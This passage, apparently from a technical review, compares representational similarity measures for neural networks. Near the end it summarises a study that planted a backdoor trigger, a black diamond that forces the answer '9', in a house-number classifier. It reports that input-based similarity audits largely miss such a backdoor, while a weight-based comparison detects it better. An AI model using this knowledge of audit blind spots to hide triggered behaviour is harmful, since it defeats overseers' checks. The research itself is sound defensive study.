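Across all the tests and networks, Jaccard similarity did best on images, and neighbour-based measures did well on graphs. CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Even the best measure for one type of data can fail a particular test, as CKA did in the test of giveaway marks with BERT.

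The good results for neighbour-based measures may not come from scoring inputs separately, because Jaccard similarity also ignores distant inputs and exact distances. Klabunde and colleagues did not include PNKA among the 24 measures, and they averaged the scores over inputs, which discards the information that only a pointwise measure provides. A more informative test would check whether the lowest-scoring images are those where a giveaway mark indicates the wrong answer.

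Newer structural measures have improved on some of these results. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, turn each centered kernel matrix into the step probabilities of a random walk between inputs and compare the walks after $t$ steps. After centering, this amounts to computing CKA between $\tilde K^t$ and $\tilde L^t$, so a larger $t$ gives even more weight to the directions with the most variance. Such a measure would do poorly on Ding and colleagues' deletion test but can still do well on other tests, which is a good reason to choose a measure based on the difference one wants to detect.

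Networks known to work the same way can also serve as the reference for a score. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They built each algorithm into a Transformer and made 100 variants of it, all at least 96% accurate. They then measured how well a linear map turns one network's representations into another's, to test whether a network's representations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of a network with a different algorithm.

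On a scale where 1 means that two sets of networks are indistinguishable, comparisons between different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and comparisons between sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. A structural measure can therefore separate networks that give the same answers by different methods. However, all 100 variants of an algorithm come from a single hand-built network, so they may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Testing several independently written versions of each algorithm would remove this doubt.

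None of these methods can detect a computation that the chosen inputs never trigger. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a network to read house numbers and then taught it to answer "9" whenever a picture had a small black diamond in the corner. It did so 96% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 81%. They then measured how much more alike two versions of the network were when both came from the same side of this change than when one came from before it and the other from after. The difference was only 0.09 when they compared outputs on ordinary pictures. It was 0.62 on marked pictures, but making those requires already knowing about the diamond.

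Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare the networks' weights, so they do not need to choose inputs. They found a difference of 0.24, or 0.43 for the part of the network that produces the answer "9". Their method works only for networks built from multiplications and additions, which excludes most current models. For other networks, a pointwise measure still depends on the choice of inputs. If two networks represent every picture in the gallery alike, every picture gets a high score, even if the networks treat a black diamond differently.
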